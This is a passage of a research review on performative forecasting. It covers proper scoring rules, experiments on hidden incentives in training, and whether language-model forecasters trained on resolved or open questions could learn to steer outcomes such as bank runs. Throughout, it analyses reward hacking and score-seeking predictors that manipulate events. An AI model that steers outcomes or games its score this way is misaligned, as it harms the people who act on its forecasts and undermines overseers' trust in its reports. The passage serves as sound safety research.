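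*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* shows that the problem extends beyond the Brier score. For every strictly proper rule and every fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, some response curve with that fixed point gives another forecast a better score. This can happen even if the world dampens the forecast's influence and there is only one fixed point. For smooth response curves drawn at random from a broad class, the probability that the best-scoring forecast is a fixed point is zero.

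Some rules come closer to rewarding honesty than others. For yes-or-no events, each smooth, strictly proper rule corresponds to a convex curve G, where G(p) is the expected score for honestly reporting p. The general form of the condition above is:

p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p) / G″(p)

A rule that keeps G′/G″ small therefore keeps the error small. If G′(p) = e^(kp), the ratio is 1/k, so a large enough k makes the error as small as the designer likes. But a large k also makes the stakes vary widely with the probability. If the slope of f never exceeds one half, keeping the error within one percentage point requires k = 50. A small mistake at a true probability of two thirds then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much as the same mistake at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another,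 and they prove that any rule that limits the error this tightly has stakes that vary in this way.

Even these rules score some self-fulfilling forecasts higher than others. Because G is convex, the best-scoring fixed point is always the highest or lowest available. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and the smallest error a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence.

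The authors also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using the Brier score and 1,000 randomly generated linear responses. In the 948 cases that finished computing, the Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of them. Because the responses were random, the results show that large errors are common in the model but don't show how often they would occur with real readers.

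Asking what would happen under each possible decision does not remove the incentive either. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) recounts an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision-maker wants a particular outcome. One action gives it a 50% chance and another a 25% chance. If an expert reports both probabilities honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first action, and the expert's average logarithmic score is −0.69. Falsely reporting 20% for the first action leads the decision-maker to choose the second, which raises the expert's average score to −0.56. The lie goes undetected because the decision-maker never takes the first action. Hudson proves that scoring two or more forecasters against one another can remove this incentive, because a more predictable outcome helps each forecaster's rivals as much as it helps the forecaster.

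### Whether training selects policies that reason about score

These results describe the best forecast, so answering the sampling argument requires a reason to expect training to move towards it. Christiano gave one in the comments on Turner's essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outscore a policy of trying to complete the task, so he usually expects gradient descent to favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He granted that this is not a theorem, but he considered a lower loss strong evidence about which model training will find.

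He asked why Turner was not equally surprised that GPT-3, an early large language model, ever came to think about the meanings of words. If it started out with only statistical associations, then by the same reasoning it would seem unable to get beyond them. Turner replied that supervised learning, unlike reinforcement learning, supplies an exact gradient towards the desired output. He also gave the example of an agent that earns reward for leaving a maze. The agent has to represent exits and walls to choose its turns, so training develops those representations. The task doesn't require it to represent where in the computer the reward is stored.

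Christiano's doubts about incomplete exploration rest on his view that reward and task completion already differ in ordinary training. How well this applies to forecasting depends on how often a model can influence the outcomes it predicts during training. If it almost never can, scores can barely distinguish a score-seeking model from an honest one.

The selection argument is strongest for general habits. Suppose levers occur in 100 unrelated settings, including bank runs, traffic and product launches, each making up 0.01% of training episodes. Training can reinforce a habit of exaggerating the risk of bank runs in only 0.01% of episodes, but it can reinforce a general habit of looking for the forecast that will score best in every episode with a lever, or 1% of the total. If both habits are equally common at first and bring the same advantage when they apply, the general one initially grows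 100 times as fast.

This reply does not refute the sampling argument, because the general habit still has to occur before training can strengthen it. But estimates based on one narrow kind of steering can be badly wrong. For example, a model that almost never exaggerates the risk of bank runs might still think about its score fairly often.

### Inner learners that plan

Turner limited his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods. A reply in a 2024 online discussion was that these methods can, through meta-learning, train a network that itself learns and plans. The outer algorithm, such as REINFORCE, then only adjusts the network's parameters, while an inner algorithm running inside the network adapts to rewards.

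One example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a high reward. If that is the left lever, a simple network with no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull it and keeps pulling it even if the rewards are swapped after training. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, learns to adapt if it receives its past rewards as input and its training includes many swaps. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, although its parameters stay fixed.

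In some versions of this game, a careful statistician would switch levers after about five failures. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 75% of the time and the bad one 25%, and the chance that a swap has just happened is 1%. Each failure triples the odds of a swap. After four failures the odds are 81 to 99, still below even, and after five they are 243 to 99. The network has learned to act as if it were doing this calculation, even though REINFORCE contains no estimate of swaps. If an input showed which lever was the good one, the network could learn to switch without any failures.

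This is a good objection to the idea that model-free training cannot produce models that optimize reward, but it does not mean that all models trained this way will do so. According to the same reply, a planning algorithm can train a network of fixed habits, and the outcome depends on the variety of the training environment, the size of the model and the amount of training.

A forecaster trained on many topics, with access to its past scores, could learn a general method for improving those scores. If it later had influence over outcomes, it might find a steering forecast within a few attempts, without any parameter updates. But it would still have to try steering forecasts or predict their effects. If its forecasts could not influence the outcome of any past question, the method it had learned might only correct miscalibrated forecasts.

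### Routes to steering without a gradient through influence

Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes even if nobody deliberately trains it with a gradient that runs through its influence on those outcomes. They differ in how much they depend on sampling.

The first is search. A model might compare possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, because its developers built it to or because it learned to. As with planning, the model can find a steering forecast this way without having sampled one before. However, the search must account for how the world will respond to the forecast. If it treats the outcome as given, the model will choose its honest estimate. If the search is learned, training must also produce it, which depends on which habits the model shows early enough for training to strengthen.

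Selection by something other than gradient descent could also produce predictors that influence outcomes. Hudson's examples are population-based training, in which developers run many models and copy the more successful ones, and economic competition. Both still require sampling, but the variation comes from differences between models. A model that always announces 95% for nervous banks never explores, yet selection can favour it over one that always announces 60%. Selection can also depend on effects that a reward for a single answer leaves out, such as a forecast making next month's questions easier. However, a market with five competing forecasters has far fewer variants than a training run with millions of rollouts.

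A model might also generalize from historical data, where it had no influence, to a setting where it does. Whether it has learned to report honest estimates or to look for the best score depends on its prior and other features of training, and the difference may appear only after deployment. The sampling argument doesn't rule out steering here, because the model could start steering after deployment without ever having sampled it in training. But because steering never occurs in training, the incentive to steer has no direct effect there, so anyone who predicts steering in this case needs evidence about how models generalize.

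Hudson's last route covers powerful models developed by some process other than gradient-based updates. How much this route depends on sampling varies with the process. Evolutionary search changes models at random and keeps the best, so it can't favour steering until some model steers. Value iteration needs no samples of steering if its model of the environment includes how depositors react to forecasts.

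## The case that the training procedure decides

Both arguments so far predict behaviour from something a developer can examine before training, either the outputs a model is likely to try or the behaviour that would score best. On a middle view, neither of these is enough, because two training procedures can use the same score and offer the same influence over outcomes, yet produce different behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with very small models in simple environments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, their term for a change that a system's behaviour causes in its own data.

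### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

Their example is a news site whose recommendation algorithm is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Some readers are easier to predict than others, so there is an incentive to raise accuracy by driving away the unpredictable ones. An algorithm that learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation gets no feedback on how that recommendation affects next week's readership, so the incentive stays hidden. If the developers instead train several copies and repeatedly keep the most accurate, a copy that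 has lost its unpredictable readers has an advantage, so the selection process reveals the incentive. The copies may still not learn to drive those readers away, because working out which articles do so may be too hard, or because better predictions bring larger gains.

A policy-gradient forecaster whose announcements can start a bank run has a revealed incentive to steer the outcome, because it would learn to do so with enough samples, though it may not in a training run of ordinary length. For a supervised learner whose updates treat the outcome as given, the incentive stays hidden no matter how many samples it trains on.

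Hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, so a recommender with no revealed incentive to change readers' tastes may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues think hiding the incentive is often better than rewarding a system for keeping tastes fixed, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments.

### Two tests with delayed influence

A learner might ignore a revealed incentive because it lacks capacity or training. Krueger and colleagues built environments simple enough to make those explanations unlikely, and called them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on code.

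In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly predicts two numbers. The second always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first is exactly 0 if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5. Otherwise, it has mean 0 and variance σ². The loss is the squared error.

Predicting 0 for both numbers minimizes the loss in any one round, with an average total squared error of σ² + 1. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to its error there but removes σ² from its error on the first, for a total of about 1.25. Steering therefore gives a lower total error whenever σ² is above 0.25.

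Gradient descent does not find this strategy. It adjusts the second prediction using only the error on the second number, which pushes the prediction back towards 0. Steering reduces the error on the first number a round later, but the update does not connect this reduction with the earlier prediction.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous choice, which it cannot see. The rewards are:

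| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner that always defects averages −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner with REINFORCE and a discount of zero, so each choice received credit only for the reward in its own round. A learner passes the test by defecting, because cooperating means giving up present reward to improve future conditions, which is the kind of influence the designers wanted the learner to ignore.

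In both tests, influence helps the predictor only in the next round, so it is more like the influence of a forecast that makes next month's questions easier to answer than that of a forecast that starts a bank run.

### Adding selection between learners

Ordinary gradient descent and REINFORCE passed the tests, almost never revealing hidden incentives. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which Hudson listed among the routes to steering. It trains many learners in parallel and, after every interval of T steps, replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. In these tests, each learner's score was its result on the last step of the interval.

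With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed both tests, although neither the score nor the update within each learner had changed. Selection happens more often when intervals are shorter, and a larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner worth copying. In the prisoner's dilemma, each learner's starting tendency to cooperate was drawn at random. With the distribution used, the most cooperative of 10 learners typically starts by cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96%.

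In the prediction test, noise in training can supply the variation, so some learners cross the threshold of 0.5 without added exploration. Suppose each update moves the second prediction a fraction η of the way towards the latest target. The prediction then fluctuates around 0 with a variance of η/(2 − η). It is above 0.5 in about 1.5% of rounds when η is 0.1, and in about 19% when η is 0.5.

### Why selection found what the learners did not

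One explanation is that selection depends on results over a longer period than the learner's own updates do. Krueger and colleagues tested this by replacing population-based training with an outer layer of REINFORCE that optimized total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer period mattered.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1, where selection was based on only one round's reward. Krueger and colleagues proposed that selection also favored cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, which raises its current reward.

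Under the payoff table, a learner that cooperates with probability p in every round has an average reward of (p − 1)/2. That is −0.05 for a learner that cooperates 90% of the time and −0.45 for one that cooperates 10% of the time. Each learner gets 1/2 more reward in rounds when it defects than in rounds when it cooperates, so REINFORCE pushes both towards defection. Comparing the two learners' average rewards instead favours the one that cooperates more often.

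A single round is a noisy basis for that comparison because a learner earns the most by defecting right after it has cooperated. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five learners, no updates within learners and selection after every round. All five cooperate and earn 0 until one switches to defection and earns 1/2, so selection copies it over a second learner. In the next round, the new defector earns 1/2, but the original one earns −1/2. If we carry the example forward, both defectors then earn −1/2 while the remaining cooperators earn 0, and selection replaces both defectors with cooperators within a few rounds.

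### Cooperation without an outer loop

Correlation can also mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues trained a Q-learner with a discount of zero that chose randomly in 10% of rounds. In 3 of the 5 runs they first present, the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

If cooperation and defection were equally common in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But the learner mostly repeats its preferred action, so its experience of cooperating comes mainly from rounds that follow cooperation. If it picks randomly between the two actions 10% of the time, it takes its preferred action 95% of the time. A learner settled on defection will estimate about −0.45 for defecting and −0.95 for cooperating, so it keeps defecting.

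A learner that mostly cooperates is less stable. Its occasional random defections usually earn 1/2, so its estimate for defecting rises until it overtakes the estimate for cooperating. The learner then starts defecting, but each defection after the first earns −1/2, so the estimate falls and the learner goes back to cooperating. In the runs that failed, both estimates stayed near −0.07, and cooperation persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 to 50,000 steps.

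This result is weaker than the one for population-based training. In a larger set of 30 runs, only 10 ended in cooperation, and all 10 began with an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row for a reward of −1/2, and with the game set as though the learner had just cooperated. Without such a start, the learner always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it doesn't estimate how often Q-learning would fail in practice.

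### What this does to the sampling argument

In the prisoner's dilemma, a typical plain learner started by cooperating in about half its rounds, but REINFORCE trained the behaviour away. Sampling a behaviour is therefore not enough to learn it, because the training procedure must also connect the behaviour with its benefit.

Population-based training favored policies that influenced outcomes, without rewarding any learner step by step for its influence. Random variation between learners served as exploration, and selection copied whole policies that happened to have done well. A developer who looked only at the updates inside each learner would have wrongly concluded that the incentive to influence outcomes was harmless.

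Selection can copy a steering learner only if one exists, and these tests made such learners easy to produce. One test offered only two actions, and the other had a threshold half a standard deviation from the honest prediction. Neither test shows that selection would find a behaviour that almost no learner displays.

Developers who rely on rare sampling would have to count the models they compare as well as the outputs each model produces. Suppose 1% of training runs yield a forecaster that steers. Choosing the best run can select a steering forecaster only if the runs include one, and the chance of that is about 7.7% with 8 runs and above 99.9% with 1,000. A company that trains several forecasters and releases the one that performs best on live questions is running a weak version of the outer loop, even if it updates each forecaster only on historical data.

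### The simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy version of the news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article a user would click, and one article drawn from its predictions took the top position. If the user's type was interested in that article, users of that type became more likely to return. Seeing an article also made that type more interested in its topic, just as repeated exposure to a false story can make people more likely to believe it.

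The experiment had 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without selection on accuracy every 10 steps. Selection made accuracy rise faster. It also made the user base and users' interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. The user base typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

The environment causes some drift under any training method, so the evidence for a revealed incentive is the extra drift under selection. Krueger and colleagues compared learners at the same accuracy and found that selection produced more drift than plain training only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that, it produced less. They suggested that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. But the comparison is hard to interpret because a more uniform user base makes prediction easier, so accuracy is partly a result of drift. The findings also depended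 on starting with roughly equal numbers of each user type and on loyalty changing faster than interests.

### Context swapping and other ways to hide an incentive

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates in one copy moves on before the benefit arrives, and the next learner in that copy receives it. Since selection ranks learners against each other, cooperating helps a competitor.

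Context swapping reduced steering to nearly the level of plain training in both tests. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation, because a learner's current action no longer indicated what had happened earlier in its new environment.

Swapping learners between copies of the environment did not noticeably reduce drift in the recommender. The copies started with the same users but diverged as different learners influenced them, so a recommendation that suited one copy could be wrong for another. Without selection, swapping mainly made learning harder. The method assumes that the copies are similar and don't affect one another. Developers could rotate several forecasters among separate local markets, but they couldn't do this with a forecaster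 whose announcements reach every depositor in a country, because there is no second copy of the country.

More recent work has also hidden incentives on purpose. *MONA* (2025) describes training an agent only on the immediate reward of each step, to prevent it from learning multi-step reward hacks. That reward includes an overseer's approval, which can reflect the overseer's expectations about the long term without using later outcomes. The 2020 experiments suggest that any such scheme could fail if developers then chose among the trained agents by their eventual results, because this selection could favour the multi-step strategies that the training was meant to prevent.

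### Searching over parameters

*Predictors as Agents*, an older online post, argued that a powerful predictor would make whichever self-fulfilling forecast it could score best on. One reply was that this depends on the training algorithm. Trying many random parameter settings and keeping the best-scoring one would find such a forecast, but gradient descent would not necessarily find it, since it only improves predictions locally.

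In the newspaper example, supervised steps settle on a forecast of 10% or 90%, where the average loss is 0.09. A random search that included forecasts near 100% would find that their average loss is only about 0.05.

An update to the post withdraws its argument as applied to trained generative models. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to outcome A and 30% to outcome B. It samples one from those probabilities and announces it, and the announced outcome comes true. A then happens 70% of the time, so the model's probabilities already match its data. Further training improves its detailed predictions about A and B but does not shift it towards B, even if B is easier to predict.

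Direct search over parameters used to seem impractical for large models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied it to language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their method makes 30 copies of a model, adds random noise εₙ to each copy's parameters and measures each copy's reward. It then updates the original:

θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ Zₙ εₙ

Here N is the number of copies and Zₙ is the reward of copy n, rescaled so that the average is 0. The update moves the model towards the noise added to the higher-scoring copies. If the reward were a forecasting score measured after people had reacted to the forecast, it would include the effects of steering, which supervised updates leave out.

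On a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, a model with half a billion parameters started at 0.1% accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised this to at most 0.5%, but the evolutionary method reached 14.4%. Qiu and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning could not find good enough answers among the weak model's outputs, whereas changing the parameters may have created models that produced better answers. This is some evidence that parameter search can make a model less limited by its prior.

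Selection does not necessarily find every exploit. Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model only for how close its answers were in length to a short correct answer. With reinforcement learning, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. The evolutionary method earned similar rewards and avoided this failure without the penalty. They propose that it favours parameter settings that still score well when changed slightly, and small changes usually stop a narrow trick from working. They had no direct evidence for this mechanism. If they are right, evolutionary search would be less likely to find a steering forecast that depends on exact wording than a general habit of making extreme forecasts.

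Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, compared updating a language model with searching without updating it. They reconstructed 32 real regulations as they stood before lawmakers closed known loopholes, and rewarded the model for strategies that scored well in a simulation of each. With the same number of rollouts, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the loopholes, sampling from the unchanged model 54%, and an evolutionary search over prompts 53%. The evolutionary search did not change the model's parameters, so it provides little evidence about population-based training. The sampling result suggests that the model could already find most of what reinforcement learning found without being updated.

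Most reinforcement learning of language models still explores by sampling different outputs from one policy. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) reports that methods that add noise to parameters have rarely been used in training on automatically checkable rewards. One recent exception, in *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026), creates several altered copies of a model, collects one answer from each and rewards answers that agree with the majority. The copies' answers therefore influence the reward by determining which answer counts as correct.

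*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the three researchers behind the 2020 experiments, proposes running the prisoner's-dilemma test on language models but reports no results. A consequence-blind model does not pursue incentives to influence its environment. The test was designed for learning algorithms, and it is unclear how to give a finished model the goal. A prompt could describe the game, but the answers might depend heavily on the prompt's wording. The researcher thought it more informative to fine-tune the model on the game with a discount of zero, and would treat cooperation after that as fairly strong evidence that the model was dangerous. A commenter objected that a cooperating model might only be imitating a person who plans ahead. The researcher suggested making the test very different from anything in the training data, perhaps by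 writing it in an invented language.

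## How often forecasting training gives the predictor any influence

Exploration can reveal a way to influence outcomes only if training contains one. Whether it does depends on when the developer collects the forecasts, who reads them and which outcomes determine the scores. Most published forecasting systems train on questions whose answers the developer already knows. A developer can also retrain a model on records of forecasts that people used, or score forecasts of events that haven't happened yet.

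| Training data | Can a forecast change the outcome it is scored on? | Can the learner detect the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that resolved before training | No | There is no effect to detect |
| Records of forecasts that people acted on | Yes, at the time of the forecast | Only under certain conditions, such as similar cases having received different forecasts |
| Open questions with private forecasts | No, unless the model has some other route | There is usually no effect to detect |
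| Open questions with published forecasts | Yes, for some questions | Yes, but less well if several rollouts share one outcome |

### Questions that have already resolved

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on real events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and showed the model news headlines from before that date. The model gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of the Brier loss. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

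The researchers call this training "strictly online" because the model trains on each question once, in chronological order, but their dataset already contained the final outcomes. On 1,265 later questions, a combination of seven forecasts from their best version had an average Brier loss of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market's prices.

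This training included exploration. One method they tested was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. They sampled four answers per question and added a small entropy bonus. However, no forecast could change a recorded outcome, so the expected number of samples in which a forecast influences the outcome is zero, however long training lasts.

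*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenForecaster, a model trained on questions drawn from old news. Language models read about 248,000 articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, wrote questions that the articles answered, and removed wording that gave the answers away. This left 52,183 questions, such as who a country's parliament would confirm as prime minister by a certain date. OpenForecaster names an answer and states the probability q that it is right. Part of its reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, and the rest depends only on whether the answer is right. The model has 8 billion parameters and was competitive with much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025.

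Chandak and colleagues found that using only the probability score as the reward hurt exploration on hard questions. A likely reason is that a model can report a probability of zero and score zero whatever answer it names, so it gains little by looking for a better one. The model failed to explore a range of possible answers, none of which could affect the event. The researchers used past events because waiting for new events to resolve would make feedback too slow. Other developers have the same practical reason to train on events the model can't influence.

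Two systems from 2026 let the model gather its own evidence. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events. The model forecast each event as of several dates before it resolved, which gave 3,965 tasks, and its search tool returned only articles available by the forecast date. It could also read whole articles and run Python code. On separate test events, its Brier loss, summed over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771.

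In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, with eight rollouts per question and a reward of one minus the Brier loss. The model searches the live web, and filters remove anything published after the question's cutoff date. The researchers report that it beat every leading commercial model they tested, with a loss of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That is a very small lead on 265 questions, and both losses are slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always predicting 50%. Training produced clearer gains over the untrained model, cutting average calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raising the share of questions answered from 79% to nearly 100%.

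An agent like this can affect the world during training, since its searches reach real websites, but it can't change its score this way because the events it forecasts are already over.

Developers of these systems put much of their effort into preventing leakage, which occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Afifi and colleagues block prediction-market sites, discard pages with late dates, and have another language model check each remaining result. These filters are meant to keep information about the outcome from reaching the forecaster, so they don't prevent steering, in which the forecast influences the outcome. A model trained on resolved questions might learn to search for leaked answers, which would be reward hacking, but it could not learn from its rewards that forecasts change events.

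### Extreme forecasts without any influence

A predictor that steers outcomes might make extreme forecasts, but a model can also drift towards them when its forecasts have no effect on outcomes. Standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model this way, 39.3% of its forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% fell in those ranges.

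Ye and colleagues derive the reason. Let q(k) be the true probability of outcome k, and let σ(k) be the standard deviation of the sampled forecasts' scores when k happens. For large groups, the division makes each update push the forecast for k towards:

[q(k)/σ(k)] / [sum of q(j)/σ(j) over all outcomes j]

For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's sampled forecasts cluster around 80%. The Brier loss is steeper when the forecast is further from the outcome, so the scores vary about four times as much if the event doesn't happen as they do if it happens. The target for the event's probability is then:

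0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2/4) ≈ 0.94

Training therefore moves an honest forecast of 80% towards 94%. As the forecast rises, the two standard deviations become more unequal and the target rises further, until the forecast and the target both reach 100%. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this. A developer who sees a model's forecasts drifting towards 0% and 100% should rule out this cause before suspecting that the model has learned to influence outcomes.

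Tests on past data can also hide influence that a model would have in use. Turtel and colleagues simulated betting one share on every test question, and the trained model made a profit of $52, compared with $39 for o1. The simulation filled each bet at the recorded price plus one cent, whatever the model had bet before. A real trader making large bets would move the price, and other people might react to the new price.

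### Records of forecasts that people acted on

When a bank uses a model's forecasts to set interest rates, the forecasts influence whether borrowers default. If the bank later retrains the model on what happened, the new model still may not learn about that influence. If the developer samples fresh forecasts for the old cases and scores them against the recorded outcomes, those outcomes reflect the influence of the old forecasts, but the new forecasts can't change them, just as with resolved Polymarket questions.

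To learn how forecasts affect outcomes, a learner has to compare what happened after different forecasts in similar cases. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask when recorded data make this possible. In their model, an outcome Y depends on a person's features X and on the forecast Ŷ that the person received:

Y = g(X, Ŷ) + noise

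To estimate the average outcome for someone with features x if the developer set the forecast to ŷ, they train a second model that predicts the outcome from both the features and the old forecast.

The main negative result is that past data can't show how forecasts affect outcomes if the old forecasts were a fixed function of the features and nothing more is known about g. People with the same features then all received the same forecast, so the data don't show what would have happened under a different one. Suppose a newspaper's forecaster rates each bank's weakness x from 0 to 1 and always announces a chance of a run of 0.8x. The true chance is 0.4x + 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the forecast. Since ŷ = 0.8x, the true chance is also 0.8x, and the forecasts look perfectly accurate. For a bank with x = 0.5, the newspaper always announces 40%, and a run follows 40% of the time. Several explanations fit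 this record equally well.

| Explanation | Chance of a run after a 40% forecast | Chance of a run after a 90% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bank's weakness matters (0.8x) | 40% | 40% |
| Both matter (0.4x + 0.5ŷ) | 40% | 65% |
| Only the forecast matters (ŷ) | 40% | 90% |

More data of the same kind would not help, because the newspaper never announces 90% for such a bank. A learner could also overestimate its influence. In a simulation with census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues fitted a model in this situation. It attributed the whole outcome to the forecast and extrapolated worse than a model that ignored forecasts. A bank forecaster that made the same mistake and planned accordingly would expect a perfect score from announcing 100%, but its average loss would be 0.30, compared with 0.24 for honestly announcing 40%.

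Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of forecasts can be recovered under any of three conditions, one of which is randomness in the forecasts. If the newspaper sometimes announces 30% and sometimes 50% for banks with x = 0.5, runs follow 35% of the time in the first group and 45% in the second, so each extra point in the forecast adds half a point to the chance of a run. By a standard calculation, about 370 banks in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The method measures the effects only of forecasts that the old model sometimes issued, so estimating the effect of a 95% forecast from these data requires assuming that the trend continues. The sampling argument therefore applies to estimating an effect as well as to reinforcing a behaviour.

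A language model that samples its answers adds some of this randomness without anyone intending it. Designers also sometimes add noise for other reasons, such as protecting privacy. But randomness has drawbacks when forecasts affect people. A bank that randomized its credit forecasts would assign interest rates at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think lending regulations would prevent.

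The forecast's effect can also be recovered if it is linear and adds to the direct effect of the features, and the forecasting model is more complex than that direct effect. Suppose the newspaper announces 0.4x + 0.4x², and the analyst knows that the direct effect of weakness on runs is proportional to x. The chance of a run is then 0.6x + 0.2x². The x² term can only come from the forecast, so the analyst divides its coefficient, 0.2, by the forecast's x² coefficient, 0.4, and gets the correct effect of one half. The same calculation would give a wrong answer if weakness itself had a curved effect on runs.

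The remaining condition is that the forecasts take only a few values, while the features vary continuously and the effects of features and forecasts add together. For example, if the newspaper rounds its forecasts to the nearest 10%, two almost identical banks on either side of a rounding boundary receive forecasts of 40% and 50%. If runs become five points more frequent at the boundary, the higher forecast caused the increase. In the simulations, with each of these conditions, the second model predicted outcomes for new forecasts about as well as a model trained on data from those forecasts, and a little noise was enough.

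These results depend on the developer having recorded the forecasts, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say benchmark datasets rarely include them. The results also assume that a forecast about one person doesn't affect anyone else. This assumption is reasonable for many loans but not for bank runs, since news of one failing bank can lead depositors to withdraw from others.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose estimating how predictions affect outcomes so that developers can anticipate harm before releasing a new model. Making this estimate does not by itself teach a model to steer outcomes, but a forecaster that plans could use it to choose a forecast that does so.

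### Live training on open questions

Developers have reasons to move towards training on open questions, which are about events that haven't happened yet. A language model may already know the outcomes of events that took place before the end of its training data, and Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that this greatly limits how many past questions are usable. Open questions avoid this problem, and new ones arise every day. They are also the only questions whose outcomes a new forecast could influence. Lee and colleagues list self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges that widespread AI forecasting would bring.

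Han, Zhang and colleagues (*FutureWorld*, 2026) built a system that trains a model on questions that haven't resolved yet. The system generates questions from 72 websites and keeps 500 a day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F on a given date. At 20:00, the model receives questions that should resolve the next day. It must search the web at least once before giving a probability, and the system samples four rollouts per question. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes and updates the model using GRPO, with the negative Brier loss as the reward.

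Some outcomes arrive late or never. Over five days of observation, the system could not retrieve an answer for an average of 35.65% of the questions, and Han and colleagues left these out of training. At that rate, about 320 questions and 1,290 rollouts a day would contribute to training updates. They trained three small open models for eight days, and the models' accuracy, Brier loss and calibration generally improved.

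FutureWorld's models forecast events that are still open, so timing doesn't rule out influence. But Han and colleagues describe storing the forecasts until the outcomes arrive and do not mention publishing them. If nobody reads a forecast, it can't affect depositors, drivers or voters. The models' only tool is a search engine, so they are unlikely to influence events in other ways. As described, FutureWorld gives its models almost as little influence as training on resolved questions does.

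If a developer published such forecasts, their influence would depend on the question. A forecast of the temperature in Dallas would not change the temperature. Han and colleagues also test their models on questions about hog prices in China and which words Google's executives will use on an earnings call. Traders might respond to a price forecast, and an executive who read that a word was likely to come up could choose to say it or avoid it. Forecasts made only a day ahead would leave readers little time to respond.

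### When several rollouts share one outcome

Publishing the forecasts would create a lever, but the way the system assigns credit would weaken the incentive to use it. A question about tomorrow has only one real outcome, which determines the score of all four rollouts. Suppose the forecasts are p₁ to p₄ and the event's chance, after any influence, is q. The expected loss of rollout i is then:

(pᵢ − q)² + q(1 − q)

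The last term, the event's variance, is the same for every rollout in the group. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so that term cancels. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the expected advantage of rollout i is:

[average of (pⱼ − q)² over the group] − (pᵢ − q)²

A rollout gains only by being closer to q than the others in its group. If it makes the event more certain, the others benefit equally, so it gets no credit for doing so.

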